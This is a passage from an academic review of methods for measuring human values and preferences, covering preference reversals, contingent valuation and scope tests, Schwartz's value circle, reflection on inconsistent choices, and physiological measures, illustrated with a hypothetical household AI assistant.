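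The researchers also trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. In the second study, models from different sessions of the same person made the same prediction for 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. For models trained on simulated answers that followed a fixed rule, the figure was 89%. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the simulated answers contained no slips, so models of a person with fixed priorities who sometimes slipped would also match on fewer than 89% of pairs.

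These participants had no stake in the outcome, and many dropped out. Still, the results suggest it is risky to train an AI system on moral questions that people answered only once. Leaving out the close cases on which people waver would not solve the problem, because those cases also reveal the most about how people weigh one consideration against another.

### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose the householder's choices imply that she would pay 20 dollars extra for a camera that stores video at home, but when her assistant asks for a price, she says 35. Repeating both tasks would show how much of the gap is noise. If the results vary widely and the two averages converge, noise was the main cause. If her choices keep implying about 20 dollars and her stated price stays near 35, noise was not the main cause.

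Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment included such repetitions, and they published part of an interview with one student who chose the safer of two bets three times. He also priced both bets three times, asking 400 points for the safer bet each time and 500, 650 and 550 for the riskier one. If he had a stable preference and symmetric noise, either his choices or his prices were wrong all three times. The probability of that is at most one in eight if the errors were independent. But they probably were not, because the experimenter reminded students of their earlier answers before the last round. To make the householder's answers more independent, the assistant could vary the details each time, as Boerstler and colleagues did.

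A consistent answer can still depend on how the question is asked. To check this, the assistant could change something that should not matter, such as whether it mentions 10 or 100 dollars before asking for a price. If her stated price moves toward the number mentioned while her choices still imply 20 dollars, the pricing question is probably faulty. If her choices also change with the layout of the shop's page, she may have no settled figure.

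In their second experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for the highest buying price instead of the lowest selling price. Selling prices for the riskier bets had averaged $3.56 above the average payout, while buying prices averaged 4 cents below it. The rate of the predicted reversal fell from 83% to 51%. The bets and participants also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole drop. But the drop suggests that inflated selling prices caused many of the reversals in the first experiment.

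With data on many householders under both methods, the developers could also find out whether the gap is predictable. If almost everyone's stated price is about 15 dollars above the figure inferred from their choices, the developers can convert one into the other. If the gap is 40 dollars for some householders and negative for others, and these differences persist when they repeat the tasks, no single correction will work. The gap may also depend on the product, much as its direction depended on the type of lottery in O'Donoghue and colleagues' analysis.

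Even when the gap is predictable, judging whether 20 or 35 dollars is closer to what the householder cares about requires evidence about how people arrive at each answer. For example, studies have found that selling prices follow the amount to win, which is a reason to give such prices less weight when one option has a single large number attached to it.

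## Do value estimates differ where they should?

Two methods can agree about a preference and still be useless for some decisions if neither result changes when the thing valued changes. If the householder says she would pay 20 dollars a year to stop one company from selling her data, she should be willing to pay more to stop a hundred, though perhaps not a hundred times more. If she says 20 dollars again, she is probably expressing how she feels about data selling in general, and her assistant can't use her answer to compare a small protection with a large one.

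Campbell and Fiske checked whether measures of different traits, such as privacy and saving, could be distinguished, while economists who use surveys to value nature have checked whether their estimates differ for different amounts of the same good.

### Paying to save 2,000 or 200,000 birds

Some people would give up money to protect a wilderness they will never visit. The value they place on it is usually called passive use value, and market choices generally don't reveal it (Carson, 2012, *Contingent Valuation*). Economists therefore estimate it by contingent valuation, a survey method in which people state what they would pay for something that has no market price. The method became important in court after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, because US law allowed damages for lost passive use value.

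In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) tested whether the amount people say they would pay rises with the amount of the good. They recruited adults at two shopping malls near Atlanta and gave them a questionnaire about migratory birds that die after landing in ponds of waste oil. A proposed rule would make the owners cover the ponds with wire nets. People wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, to prevent the deaths. Each person saw one of three versions, in which the ponds killed 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

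The average payments were 80, 78 and 88 dollars, and the median was 25 dollars in all three groups. Individual answers ranged from nothing to more than 1,000 dollars, and each group gave fewer than 300 usable ones, so the averages are imprecise. The true change in average payment from the smallest to the largest programme could plausibly be anywhere from −21 to +37 dollars. The study could therefore have missed an increase in payment of almost half, but even that would be small for a hundredfold increase in birds.

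The questionnaire may have made the difference hard to notice, because it also described the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of the region's 8.5 million migratory birds. Someone who paid attention to these phrases could have thought all three problems were small. Desvousges and colleagues included the percentages because people in earlier focus groups had often worked them out.

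Exxon, which faced a damages claim, paid for the research. In a foreword to the 2010 edition, team member Kevin Boyle writes that the researchers chose their questions without guidance from the company. In his preface, William Desvousges thanks Exxon staff for guidance on all aspects of the research, but says he had expected the survey to pass the test.

The team also asked 1,607 people about limiting the damage from oil spills. People offered to pay no more for a programme covering all spills than for one covering only small spills. The form of the question affected their answers much more than what the programme covered. When the researchers asked people whether they would pay 1,000 dollars, 34% agreed, but when people named their own figure, only 3% named 1,000 dollars or more.

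### A price or an attitude?

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that people answer such questions by expressing an attitude, meaning a tendency to view something more or less favourably. On their account, someone who reads about the ponds pictures a typical case, perhaps an exhausted bird soaked in oil, and how strongly she feels about it determines how many dollars she offers. The number of birds isn't part of the picture, so it has little effect unless something draws her attention to it.

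Kahneman and Ritov had 1,441 museum visitors judge some of 37 public issues, each with a proposed remedy. Each visitor answered only one kind of question: what they would pay, how strongly they supported the remedy, how important the problem was, or how much satisfaction they would get from contributing. Kahneman and Ritov ranked the issues by the average answer to each question. The ranking by payment correlated .84 with the ranking by support, .76 with importance and .84 with satisfaction. The four rankings had reliabilities between .85 and .90, so Spearman's correction for unreliability raises these correlations to about .98, .87 and .95.

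The correlations between stated payments and importance ratings are excellent evidence of convergent validity if a payment measures how much people care about an issue. They are a problem if the payment is a price, because a price should depend on how much of the good the buyer gets and what else the money could buy, while a rating of importance need not. However, the correlations compare averages for different issues, so they don't show whether one person's payments match her own ratings.

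High correlations also don't prove that two questions measure the same thing. In another study by Kahneman and colleagues, people read about companies that had harmed customers and judged how outrageous the company's behaviour was, how severely a court should punish it, or how much it should pay in punitive damages. Across 28 cases, these judgments correlated between .80 and .92. But when the researchers varied the severity of the harm, ratings of outrage stayed the same while the other two judgments changed. Varying the size of the company changed only the damages. So people's dollar answers did differ from their attitudes when a relevant fact was easy to interpret. To find out whether two highly correlated measures differ, researchers may need to change something that should affect only one of them.

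### The scope test

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write rules for assessing oil-spill damages, so it appointed a panel to decide whether contingent valuation was reliable enough to use. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) point out that nothing outside a survey can confirm a passive use value. They conclude that the answers should at least be internally consistent before anyone trusts them.

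The panel accepted that people might pay less for each additional bird. But people offered a substantial amount to save the first 2,000 birds and apparently nothing extra for the next 198,000. That is hard to explain as a consistent set of choices. The panel knew of the objection to the percentages but still thought the result raised serious questions.

It therefore called for surveys to show that answers change with the size of the environmental damage. Economists call this a scope test. In the usual version, researchers describe different amounts of a good to separate groups and check whether the group told about the larger amount offers to pay significantly more.

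Any significant increase in payment passes the test, however small relative to the increase in the good. The table shows results that Kahneman and colleagues collected from several research teams. The last column converts each result into the percentage rise in payment when the amount of the good doubles, assuming that every doubling has the same percentage effect.

| What people valued | Increase in amount | Increase in payment | Increase per doubling |
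|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing bird deaths | 100 times | 10% | 1% |
| Protecting wilderness areas | 57 times | 28% | 4% |
| Reducing a risk from drinking water | 600 times | 300% | 16% |
| Preventing road injuries | 3 times | 29% | 17% |

The water study comes from Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell, two leading defenders of contingent valuation. People offered $3.78 to remove the smallest risk of death and $15.23 to remove one about 600 times as large. This increase would pass a scope test if the samples were large enough, but Kahneman and colleagues consider it far too small to be consistent with economic theory. Fifteen dollars is a small share of most people's income, so a tight budget can't explain why they didn't offer much more.

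Carson rejects the claim that people who answer these surveys typically ignore scope. He argues in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* and elsewhere that well-designed surveys often pass scope tests, and he and other defenders blame many of the failures on poor technique. That explanation is plausible for the birds study, since the percentages alone could have weakened the result. But better technique would have to produce much larger increases than those in the table before a stated payment could serve as a price for different amounts.

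The type of increase matters too. Carson and colleagues surveyed people about wildlife that the pesticide DDT had harmed in Los Angeles Harbor. Some people valued the recovery of two little-known fish, while others valued the recovery of the same fish plus bald eagles and peregrine falcons. The second group offered more, as the scope test requires. Kahneman and colleagues object that people may care more about eagles than about obscure fish. The higher offers don't show that people would pay more to save more of the same animal.

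The economist Peter Diamond and colleagues proposed a stricter check, the add-up test. What someone would pay for two parts together should equal what she would pay for one, plus what she would pay for the other once she has the first, after allowing for the money she has spent. Survey answers can fail this test badly. In one study, people offered an average of 85 dollars for protection from oil spills off Alaska when asked about it alone. When people first stated a payment for environmental programmes in general and then divided it up, oil-spill protection received 29 cents.

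The same problem could affect the household assistant. If it asks about one company at a time, the householder might offer 20 dollars to stop each of a hundred companies from selling her data, or 2,000 dollars in total. If it asks about all hundred at once, she might offer 30 dollars in total. If the assistant adds up the separate answers, it could buy a 1,000-dollar protection plan that she would not have chosen.

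Boyle argues that scope tests with separate groups are harder for people than shopping, because shoppers can see the small and large versions side by side. Kahneman and colleagues agree that amounts have more effect when the same person sees several. In one experiment, however, people divided money among species that had declined by different percentages, and they gave about as much extra for a severe decline in an unpopular species as in a popular one. If people cared about the number of animals saved, the severity of the decline should have mattered more for the species they liked more. So an assistant that shows the householder several amounts together still needs to check how her answers combine the amount with her feelings about the subject.

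### Good agreement on average

Contingent valuation does better when researchers compare its results with values inferred from behaviour, such as what visitors spend to reach a lake or how much more people pay for houses in areas with clean air. *Contingent Valuation and Revealed Preference Methodologies* (Carson, Flores and colleagues, 1996) draws on 83 studies that allowed 616 such comparisons, mostly for outdoor recreation. The ratio of the survey value to the value from behaviour averaged 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.96), with a median of 0.75.

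The average ratio is less informative than it looks. If a survey gives half the behavioural value for one good and twice the behavioural value for another, the ratios of 0.5 and 2 average 1.25. The inverted ratios also average 1.25, so each method seems to give values 25% higher than the other. In a 1995 draft, Carson and colleagues also calculated the inverted ratios, dividing behavioural values by survey values, and a few extreme cases raised the average to 5.67. The median doesn't have this problem. The median inverted ratio was 1.34, which is equivalent to 0.75 when survey values are divided by behavioural values, so surveys typically gave somewhat lower values.

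In the draft, Carson and colleagues found a rank correlation between the two methods of .78 to .92 across the comparisons, depending on how they treated outliers and studies with many comparisons. They consider this evidence of convergent validity only, because estimates from behaviour also rest on assumptions, such as how much travel time is worth.

Boyle reports that Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies in 2005 and found that hypothetical payments exceeded cash payments by a median of 35%. A survey can therefore give lower values than a travel-cost model but higher values than people's actual payments.

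Survey estimates can also match estimates from behaviour on average while completely failing to distinguish between amounts. Suppose visitors' behaviour implies that cleaning 1, 10 and 100 kilometres of a river is worth 40, 80 and 160 dollars to the average household, but a survey gives 80 dollars each time. The ratios of survey to behaviour are 2, 1 and 0.5, so the median is exactly 1. A reviewer who looked only at the median would conclude that the survey works well, even though its estimates don't change with the length of river cleaned.

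The rank correlation can also be high despite this failure. The 616 comparisons include goods as different as a day's fishing and the prevention of a death. Both methods can rank these correctly even if one method hardly responds to changes in the amount of a given good.

Carson and colleagues could also include a good only if there was some behaviour to compare with the survey estimates. The birds study concerned passive use value, which people don't reveal through their behaviour. Carson and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence for using surveys to value a fishing trip, but much weaker evidence for using them to value birds that people will never see.

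### Schwartz's circle of values

To judge whether estimates of different values are also separate enough, researchers first need to know how closely those values should be related. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values predicts this by arranging ten values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism, which is next to self-direction. Conformity and tradition share one segment.

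Neighbouring values on the circle have related motives, so they should correlate positively. Power and achievement, for example, both concern social standing. Values on opposite sides conflict, so people who give one high priority should tend to give the other low priority. Someone who wants control over other people will often have to act against universalism, which includes concern for everyone's welfare. Values about a quarter of the circle apart should be roughly unrelated. In an idealised version, the correlation between two values is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites.

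A questionnaire can fail to show this pattern even if the theory is right, because some people rate everything as important. Suppose privacy and saving correlate at −.40 among householders and neither is related to concern for the environment. Each rating is the sum of two parts:

rating = value + rating habit

The habit raises or lowers all of a person's ratings by the same amount. If each value and the habit have a variance of 1 and the habit is unrelated to the values, each rating has a variance of 2, and the covariance between any two ratings rises by 1. Ratings of privacy and saving then correlate at (−.40 + 1) / 2 = .30, and ratings of unrelated values at (0 + 1) / 2 = .50. Householders who rate privacy higher therefore tend to rate saving higher too, even though those who care more about privacy tend to care less about saving.

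Schwartz therefore advises researchers to centre scores in many analyses by subtracting each person's average rating. Suppose one householder rates privacy, saving and the environment 7, 6 and 5, and another rates them 4, 3 and 2. After centring, both have scores of 1, 0 and −1. Asking people to rank the values has a similar effect, since both householders would put privacy first and the environment last. Developers who train AI systems on human feedback face a related choice between ratings and comparisons.

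Centring removes the rating habit, but it also changes the correlations between the values:

| Pair | True values | Ratings | Centred ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and saving | −.40 | .30 | −.66 |
| Privacy and environment | 0 | .50 | −.41 |
| Saving and environment | 0 | .50 | −.41 |

The negative correlations arise because each person's centred scores must add up to zero. For k scores with the same variance v and an average covariance c, the variance of their sum must also be zero:

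0 = kv + k(k − 1)c

The average correlation, c / v, is therefore −1 / (k − 1). This is −.50 for three values and −.11 for ten, regardless of what people care about. Ranks have the same property because their total is fixed, which is why the householders in the earlier matrix ranked twenty values rather than three.

This makes Schwartz's predictions harder to test. If ten values were evenly spaced around a perfect circle, the average correlation between them would also be −.11, so centred scores automatically match the theory's average. A negative correlation between two centred scores is therefore weak evidence that the two values conflict. The order of the correlations is more informative, and researchers can compare it with the order of the values around the circle. In the example, privacy and saving have the lowest correlation in every column, because the rating habit shifts all the pairs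 equally and centring doesn't change which pair is lowest.

Centring also discards information. The householder who gave ratings of 7, 6 and 5 may really care more about all three values than the one who gave 4, 3 and 2. Her assistant can choose between a private camera and a cheap one without this information, but needs it to predict whether she would give up an evening to compare cameras, because her time isn't one of the three values.

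The effect on a multitrait–multimethod matrix can be even more misleading. Suppose the developers centre each householder's three scores within each method in the earlier matrix. Measures of the same value by different methods then correlate at .42 instead of .36. Correlations between different values fall from .07 to −.21 across methods and from .32 to −.50 within one method. Part of the improvement is real, because centring removes the method effect. But the third criterion now only requires measures of the same value to correlate above −.50, so two methods with nothing in common would pass with a correlation of 0.

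The second criterion also becomes too easy to meet. In each row and column of the block that compares two methods, the three correlations now add up to zero, so if the one on the diagonal is positive, the other two must average below zero. Any agreement between the methods therefore looks specific to each value.

With twenty values instead of three, the forced correlation averages −.05, which distorts the results only slightly. The developers could also estimate the rating habit from householders' answers about many unrelated subjects and subtract that estimate instead of the average of the three scores. The privacy, saving and environment scores would no longer have to add up to zero, so a low correlation between two of them would again be evidence about what the householders value.

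## Do considered judgments agree with choices?

Considered judgments often conflict with choices. When researchers show people that their choices conflict with a principle they endorse, people change the choices more often than they give up the principle, but they leave many conflicts unresolved.

A considered judgment counts as a separate method because it makes people weigh things they can ignore when they shop or fill in a questionnaire. The householder can rate privacy 6 out of 7 without thinking about her loyalty card, but she has to think about it when her assistant compares it with the private camera and asks which decision she stands by. But her reply isn't fully independent of her purchases, because the assistant has just reminded her of them. If the developers want to compare considered judgments with choices in a multitrait–multimethod matrix, they should ask about products that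 aren't in the purchase records.

### Which method should prevail?

Suppose the householder thinks it over and says she regrets signing up for the card, but she keeps using it every week. Before it signs her up for another card, her assistant has to decide whether her regret or her continued use is better evidence of what she values.

One argument for her judgment is that a purchase can rest on a mistake. Some philosophers hold that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she had deliberated fully and made no errors. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, draw on such accounts to justify giving revised choices more weight than first ones. Nobody reaches those ideal conditions, so they assume that coming closer to them gives better evidence, which they concede may be false. For example, a householder who spends an hour on a misleading leaflet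 about encryption may end up further from her informed preference than if she had never read it. They also cite the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who warns that assuming such ideal preferences is a problem if people's actual behaviour gives no evidence about them.

Another argument starts from Scheffler's view that people give weight to what they value when they make decisions. Liscio and colleagues infer from it that if values guided a deliberate choice, they should appear in the reasons the person gives for it. This goes further than Scheffler's claim. The householder might care a great deal about privacy when she buys a camera and then write only about picture quality, because privacy seemed too obvious to mention. The inference also doesn't cover choices people make without deliberating. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral choices come from intuition rather than reasoning,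 in which case the reasons people write down may be made up afterwards.

Economists usually infer preferences from choices. A person gives something up when making a real choice, whereas the householder gives up nothing by telling her assistant that she regrets the card. Asking for reasons can also do harm. According to Benjamin and colleagues, many studies have found that giving reasons helps people solve classroom maths problems but can worsen decisions that depend on feelings.

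### Rules that people endorse and break

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error" when he reversed one of his own preferences. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people also see their inconsistent choices as errors. They asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, about six rules from decision theory. Under one rule, removing an option that a person didn't choose should not change their choice. Suppose gamble A offers a 20% chance of $10, B a 40% chance of $6 and C a 20% chance of $7. Someone who picks A from all three, but picks B when only A and B are available, breaks this rule.

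For each rule, participants decided whether to let it determine a choice for them or to choose for themselves. One randomly selected decision determined their pay, so endorsing a rule could affect their earnings. Participants endorsed the rules about 85% of the time. They then chose between lotteries that had led people in earlier studies to break the rules.

People who had endorsed a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Few people rejected any rule, so the comparison is imprecise, but it provides no evidence that endorsing a rule made people more likely to follow it.

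Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed participants each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and their lottery choices. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. The researchers had also offered the opposite of each rule, to find out how readily people endorse any rule an experimenter shows them. The opposite of the rule above would give someone B from the pair because she had picked A from the three. Only about 10% of participants endorsed these opposite rules. The table shows what people did about the conflicts, including those in a later online experiment.

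| | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory (468 conflicts) | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Six opposite rules, laboratory (124 conflicts) | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Independence, online (471 conflicts) | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online (216 conflicts) | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

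In the laboratory, participants changed their choices to fit a standard rule more than twice as often as they did to fit an opposite rule. Participants who endorsed both a rule and its opposite showed the same pattern, changing their choices in 40% of conflicts with the standard rule and 19% of conflicts with the opposite. The difference is therefore probably not explained by people who endorsed opposite rules being more confused than the rest.

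Participants changed their choices in 78% of conflicts with the rule about A, B and C, but in only 29% of conflicts with a rule that favours a lottery with better chances of higher prizes. Although that rule was the most popular of the six, participants left almost half of their conflicts with it unresolved. They may not have seen how it applied. Tiredness may also have contributed, since in a version of the experiment with more conflicts to review, participants left 33% of the first ones unresolved and 65% of the last ones.

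Some people may choose not to resolve a conflict between a rule they endorse and their choices. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) raises the possibility that they consider their violations rational, which would suggest that the standard theory is the wrong benchmark for their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck also cite an argument by Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues that a person can endorse a rule in general and still make exceptions, without having to revise the rule or the choice.

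The online experiment, with 500 people, weakens the case for independence. Under this rule, someone who prefers gamble A to gamble B should also prefer a coin toss between A and some third prize to a coin toss between B and the same prize. An assistant that ranks options by their expected reward relies on this rule. But online participants changed their choices to fit independence no more often than to fit its opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that answers were noisier online. Whatever the cause, these revisions are poor evidence that independence itself appealed to people.

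Participants also took a test of whether they stop to check an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. If careful thought drove the revisions, we might expect the opposite pattern.

### Reconsidering retirement investments

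Benjamin and colleagues showed people pairs of their own choices instead of asking them to endorse rules. In their experiment, 596 Cornell University students made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and 237 of them repeated the task two to four weeks later. The researchers presented the same investments in seven ways. For example, one screen showed an investment as two steps, each with a 50% chance of going well, while another listed the possible retirement incomes with their overall chances. The returning students' answers to such pairs of screens initially conflicted 26% of the time.

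The students then saw their conflicting answers side by side, and the researchers asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices or whether the choices should be the same. Students could keep both answers, change either one or switch both. They also saw about as many pairs that were already consistent. Changes to those pairs showed how often people change an answer just because they are asked again.

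Students who came twice made 46% of their conflicting pairs consistent, but changed only 2% of the consistent pairs. They also revised 73% of their circular preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Over the two sessions, conflicts between screens fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible.

One kind of conflict did not become less common. Students sometimes made a different choice at age 50 depending on whether they had chosen a risky investment at 35 or had found themselves with one. These answers conflicted 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end. If students had been removing every inconsistency the researchers pointed out, this kind should have declined too.

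Students' revised choices were slightly riskier on average, but reflection may not have made the students less risk averse. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a model that separates risk aversion from random error. They estimated that the variance of the error fell by about 70% and found no clear change in average risk aversion. By their estimates, most students already preferred the riskier options, so their errors were mostly safe choices, and correcting those errors made their choices riskier on average. But the model assumes that people's real preferences follow expected utility theory, so it treats any departure from the theory as error, even one that a student endorses on reflection.

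### Choices and written reasons in a Dutch survey

Liscio and colleagues compared choices with written reasons in a 2020 survey on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 participants explained at least one choice. The policies included having the municipality take the lead and leaving matters to the market. Four readers had already marked the values in the explanations, and the researchers used the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

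To estimate values from choices alone, the researchers first linked a value to a policy if at least 20 explanations of that policy, across all participants, mentioned that value. A person's score for a value is the total points she gave to the policies linked to it. To estimate values from explanations alone, they counted how often a person mentioned each value.

The choice scores have a serious flaw because the way the researchers linked values to policies fixes parts of the ranking, whatever a person chooses. They linked cost-effectiveness to all six policies, so it scores 100 for everyone and no other value can outrank it. They also linked cooperation to every policy they had linked to leadership, plus one more, so nobody's choices can put leadership ahead of cooperation.

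Three further methods combine choices with explanations. The first uses the explanations only to break ties. The second removes the link between a value and a policy if the person didn't mention that value when explaining the policy, but her choices rank it above one she did mention. The third compares her explanations of different policies. If she justifies one policy by leadership and another by self-determination, it stops counting self-determination towards the first policy and leadership towards the second.

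Suppose a resident gives 40 points to the municipality taking the lead, 30 to residents acting for themselves and 30 to large-scale generation in a few places. She explains only the first choice and mentions only leadership. Removing links then changes her scores as follows:

| Value | Score from choices alone | Score after removing links |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 60 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 60 |
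| Leadership | 70 | 70 |
| Cooperation | 70 | 70 |
| Self-determination | 70 | 70 |

Three values now tie for first place, and the tie-breaking method puts leadership ahead because she mentioned it. Cooperation also now outranks cost-effectiveness, although she mentioned neither. That order reflects the method rather than her reasons, because cost-effectiveness lost points for starting above leadership, while cooperation started level with leadership and kept its points.

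To test the methods, two evaluators who knew the survey read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. When both judged the same pair, they agreed only 45% of the time, compared with about 27% expected by chance. On the pairs where they agreed, a ranking that applied all three combined methods in sequence matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as the ranking from choices alone. The ranking from explanations alone did about as well as the combined one, so the choices added little.

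This is weak evidence that explanations reveal values better than choices do. The evaluators read the same explanations the methods used, so if a participant left out or made up a value, both could be wrong. The evaluators also judged only pairs of values on which the methods disagreed, and the choice scores had the built-in flaw. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that asking the participants themselves would have been better.

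Since asking every participant would take a lot of effort, the researchers also tested a strategy for deciding whom to ask first. They trained a language model to identify the values in the explanations. The strategy picked the people whose choices and explanations gave the most different rankings, because the researchers expected the model to make its worst mistakes on those people's explanations. To simulate the replies, they retrained the model with the readers' labels for those explanations, then repeated the process. The strategy was not clearly better than picking people at random or picking the explanations the model was least sure about.

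The researchers' measure of disagreement may help explain this. It adds 2 points for each pair of values that the two rankings put in opposite order and 1 for each pair tied in only one ranking, for a maximum of 20 with five values. Someone who mentions only one value leaves the other four tied, which creates six tied pairs. If her choices produce no ties, she scores at least 6 even if both rankings put the same value first. The average score was 8. The strategy therefore tended to pick people who had written little, and their short contributions gave the model little to learn from. Liscio and colleagues add that the estimates depended mainly on how well the model read the explanations, and that this improved about equally under all three approaches.

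### Does reflection reveal a value or create one?

A revised answer may reflect what a person valued all along, a new preference she constructed during the exercise, or an attempt to do what the experimenter seems to want.

Benjamin and colleagues asked students why they had revised conflicting answers. In 46% of the replies, students said their first choice had been a mistake, and in another 38% they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers take both as signs that students endorsed consistency, because deliberation may have helped them understand their preferences. But students would also give the second reason if the exercise had given them a new preference. That preference would not measure what they valued before, though a philosopher who gives priority to informed preferences might welcome the change.

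Students gave doing what the experimenters wanted as their reason for only 1% of revisions and 3% of refusals to revise, although people may not notice such an influence or may not want to admit it. The consistent pairs don't rule out this influence either. They show that a second question is not enough to change people's answers, but on the conflicting pairs the screen also pointed out that the answers differed. The opposite rules in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiments are a better check because they test whether people will adjust their choices to an unappealing rule.

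People sometimes become more consistent even when nobody points out a conflict. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman, who let people revise earlier risky choices without mentioning any rule. An index of consistency with expected utility theory, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.68 to 0.76. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, by contrast, people read arguments for and against independence and found the one against it more convincing. Considered judgments may therefore depend on how researchers prompt reflection, just as prices and choices depend on the task. The developers of the household assistant would need to try more than one kind of prompt.

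If a revision only followed a cue, it should fade once the cue is gone. In the retirement study, students' average number of sets of circular preferences fell from 1.1 to 0.1 during the first session. It was back to 0.8 at the start of the second session, weeks later, so most of the improvement had disappeared. Yet students' final answers in the two sessions matched 72% of the time, slightly more often than their first answers, which matched 68% of the time. If students had made their answers consistent by changing them in arbitrary directions, the final answers should not have matched better. But both sets of final answers followed the same prompts, so they don't show what students would have chosen without prompts.

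The developers could run a more direct test with 200 householders who own the private camera and have the loyalty card. Suppose the assistant points out the tension to a random half, and 60 of these 100 cancel the card. Two months later, another shop offers all 200 a similar card. If 60% of the prompted group refuse it but only 30% of the others do, the revision has lasted beyond the conversation and carried over to a new decision. If 30% of both groups refuse, the effect has faded.

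The assistant could also vary the order of its prompts, mentioning the camera first to 50 of the prompted householders and the card first to the other 50. If 45 people in one group cancel and only 15 in the other, the order decided the outcome for many of them. Similar numbers in both groups would make an order effect unlikely.

Even a lasting revision that doesn't depend on the order could reflect a new value, because a good argument can change someone's values permanently. If the people who cancelled had already been refusing tracking and ranking privacy highly months before, they were probably acting on an existing concern. If nothing in the earlier data predicts who cancels, the conversation may have created the concern, or it may have told people something they didn't know, such as what the card's operator does with their data. To test the second explanation, the assistant could give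 some householders the facts about the card without mentioning the camera. If they cancel at the same rate, the conversation probably changed what people believed about the card rather than how much they valued privacy.

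## Do bodily and affective measures agree with choices and reports?

Bodily measures agree only weakly with choices and self-reports. The feelings people expect from an option match their choices better, but not perfectly. Some disagreement is predictable, because each of these measures records how much a person values something only indirectly, through a reaction such as sweating or hesitation that accompanies valuing under certain conditions.

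### What each measure records

| Measure | What it records | What it should agree with |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance, pupil size | Arousal | How much an outcome matters, whether it is good or bad |
| Activity in the brain's reward regions | Changes in blood oxygen during a task | How attractive an option is at that moment |
| Response time | How long a decision takes | How far apart in value two options are |
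| Reported feeling | What people say they feel or expect to feel | Value, so far as they value things for how those things make them feel |

Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, and people sweat more when they are excited, afraid or angry. Arousal also widens pupils, as do mental effort and dim light. Neither measure shows whether the person likes what she sees. Suppose five events are worth −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10 to the householder, and her arousal at each is 10, 5, 0, 5 and 10. Her arousal equals the absolute size of each value, but its correlation with the values is 0. If the assistant tested only the three events worth 0, 5 and 10, the correlation would be 1.

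Response time has a similar limit. People tend to decide quickly when one option is clearly better, and in the kidney study participants took longer over answers they later changed. But if someone is slow to choose between two cameras, that shows only that the cameras are close in value to her, and she may want both or neither.

Reported feelings do indicate whether a feeling is positive or negative. Like ratings of values, they are answers to questions, so we should expect them to agree better with those ratings than with sweat or pupil size.

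### Feeling, expression and physiology

Many theories of emotion hold that feelings, facial expressions and bodily responses change together. Mauss, Levenson and colleagues tested this within individuals in *The tie that binds?* (2005), tracking each person's feelings, face and physiology from second to second during a film that made people amused and sad. Feelings and facial expressions moved together closely, but physiology was only modestly related to either. More intense amusement went with closer agreement between face and body, while more intense sadness did not.

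These results concern moments within one person's experience. Differences between people in how much they sweat therefore can't explain the weak link.

One explanation is that a fast, automatic system drives bodily responses, while a slower, reflective one shapes what people report and do. *Culture Moderates the Relationship Between Emotional Fit and Collective Aspects of Well-Being* describes this proposal, which implies that measures of the same system should agree better than measures of different systems. *Emotional Coherence Under Hypoxia and Aging* sets out another explanation, that people form conscious feelings by interpreting bodily signals in light of their situation and goals. A racing heart could then accompany fear on one occasion and excitement on another. Both explanations predict modest agreement even with perfect instruments.

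### Brain activity and risk taking

Tisdall and colleagues scanned 116 young adults from the Basel and Berlin study of risk preference while they did two tasks for money. Participants played the balloon game and accepted or rejected 144 gambles, each with an even chance of a gain or a loss. The researchers focused on three brain regions. Earlier work had linked the nucleus accumbens to seeking rewards, the anterior insula to holding back from risk, and the anterior cingulate cortex to controlling choices. People who take more risks should therefore show more activity in the nucleus accumbens and less in the other two when they take a risk.

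The table gives correlations across participants. "Activity" means the extra activity when people took a risk, compared with when they rejected a gamble or pumped a balloon with no money attached.

| | Nucleus accumbens | Anterior insula | Anterior cingulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity and risk taking, both in the gambles | −.42 | −.52 | −.37 |
| Activity and risk taking, both in the balloon game | −.24 | −.20 | −.26 |
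| Activity in the balloon game and risk taking in the gambles | −.03 | .02 | .07 |
| Activity in the two tasks | .22 | −.17 | −.14 |

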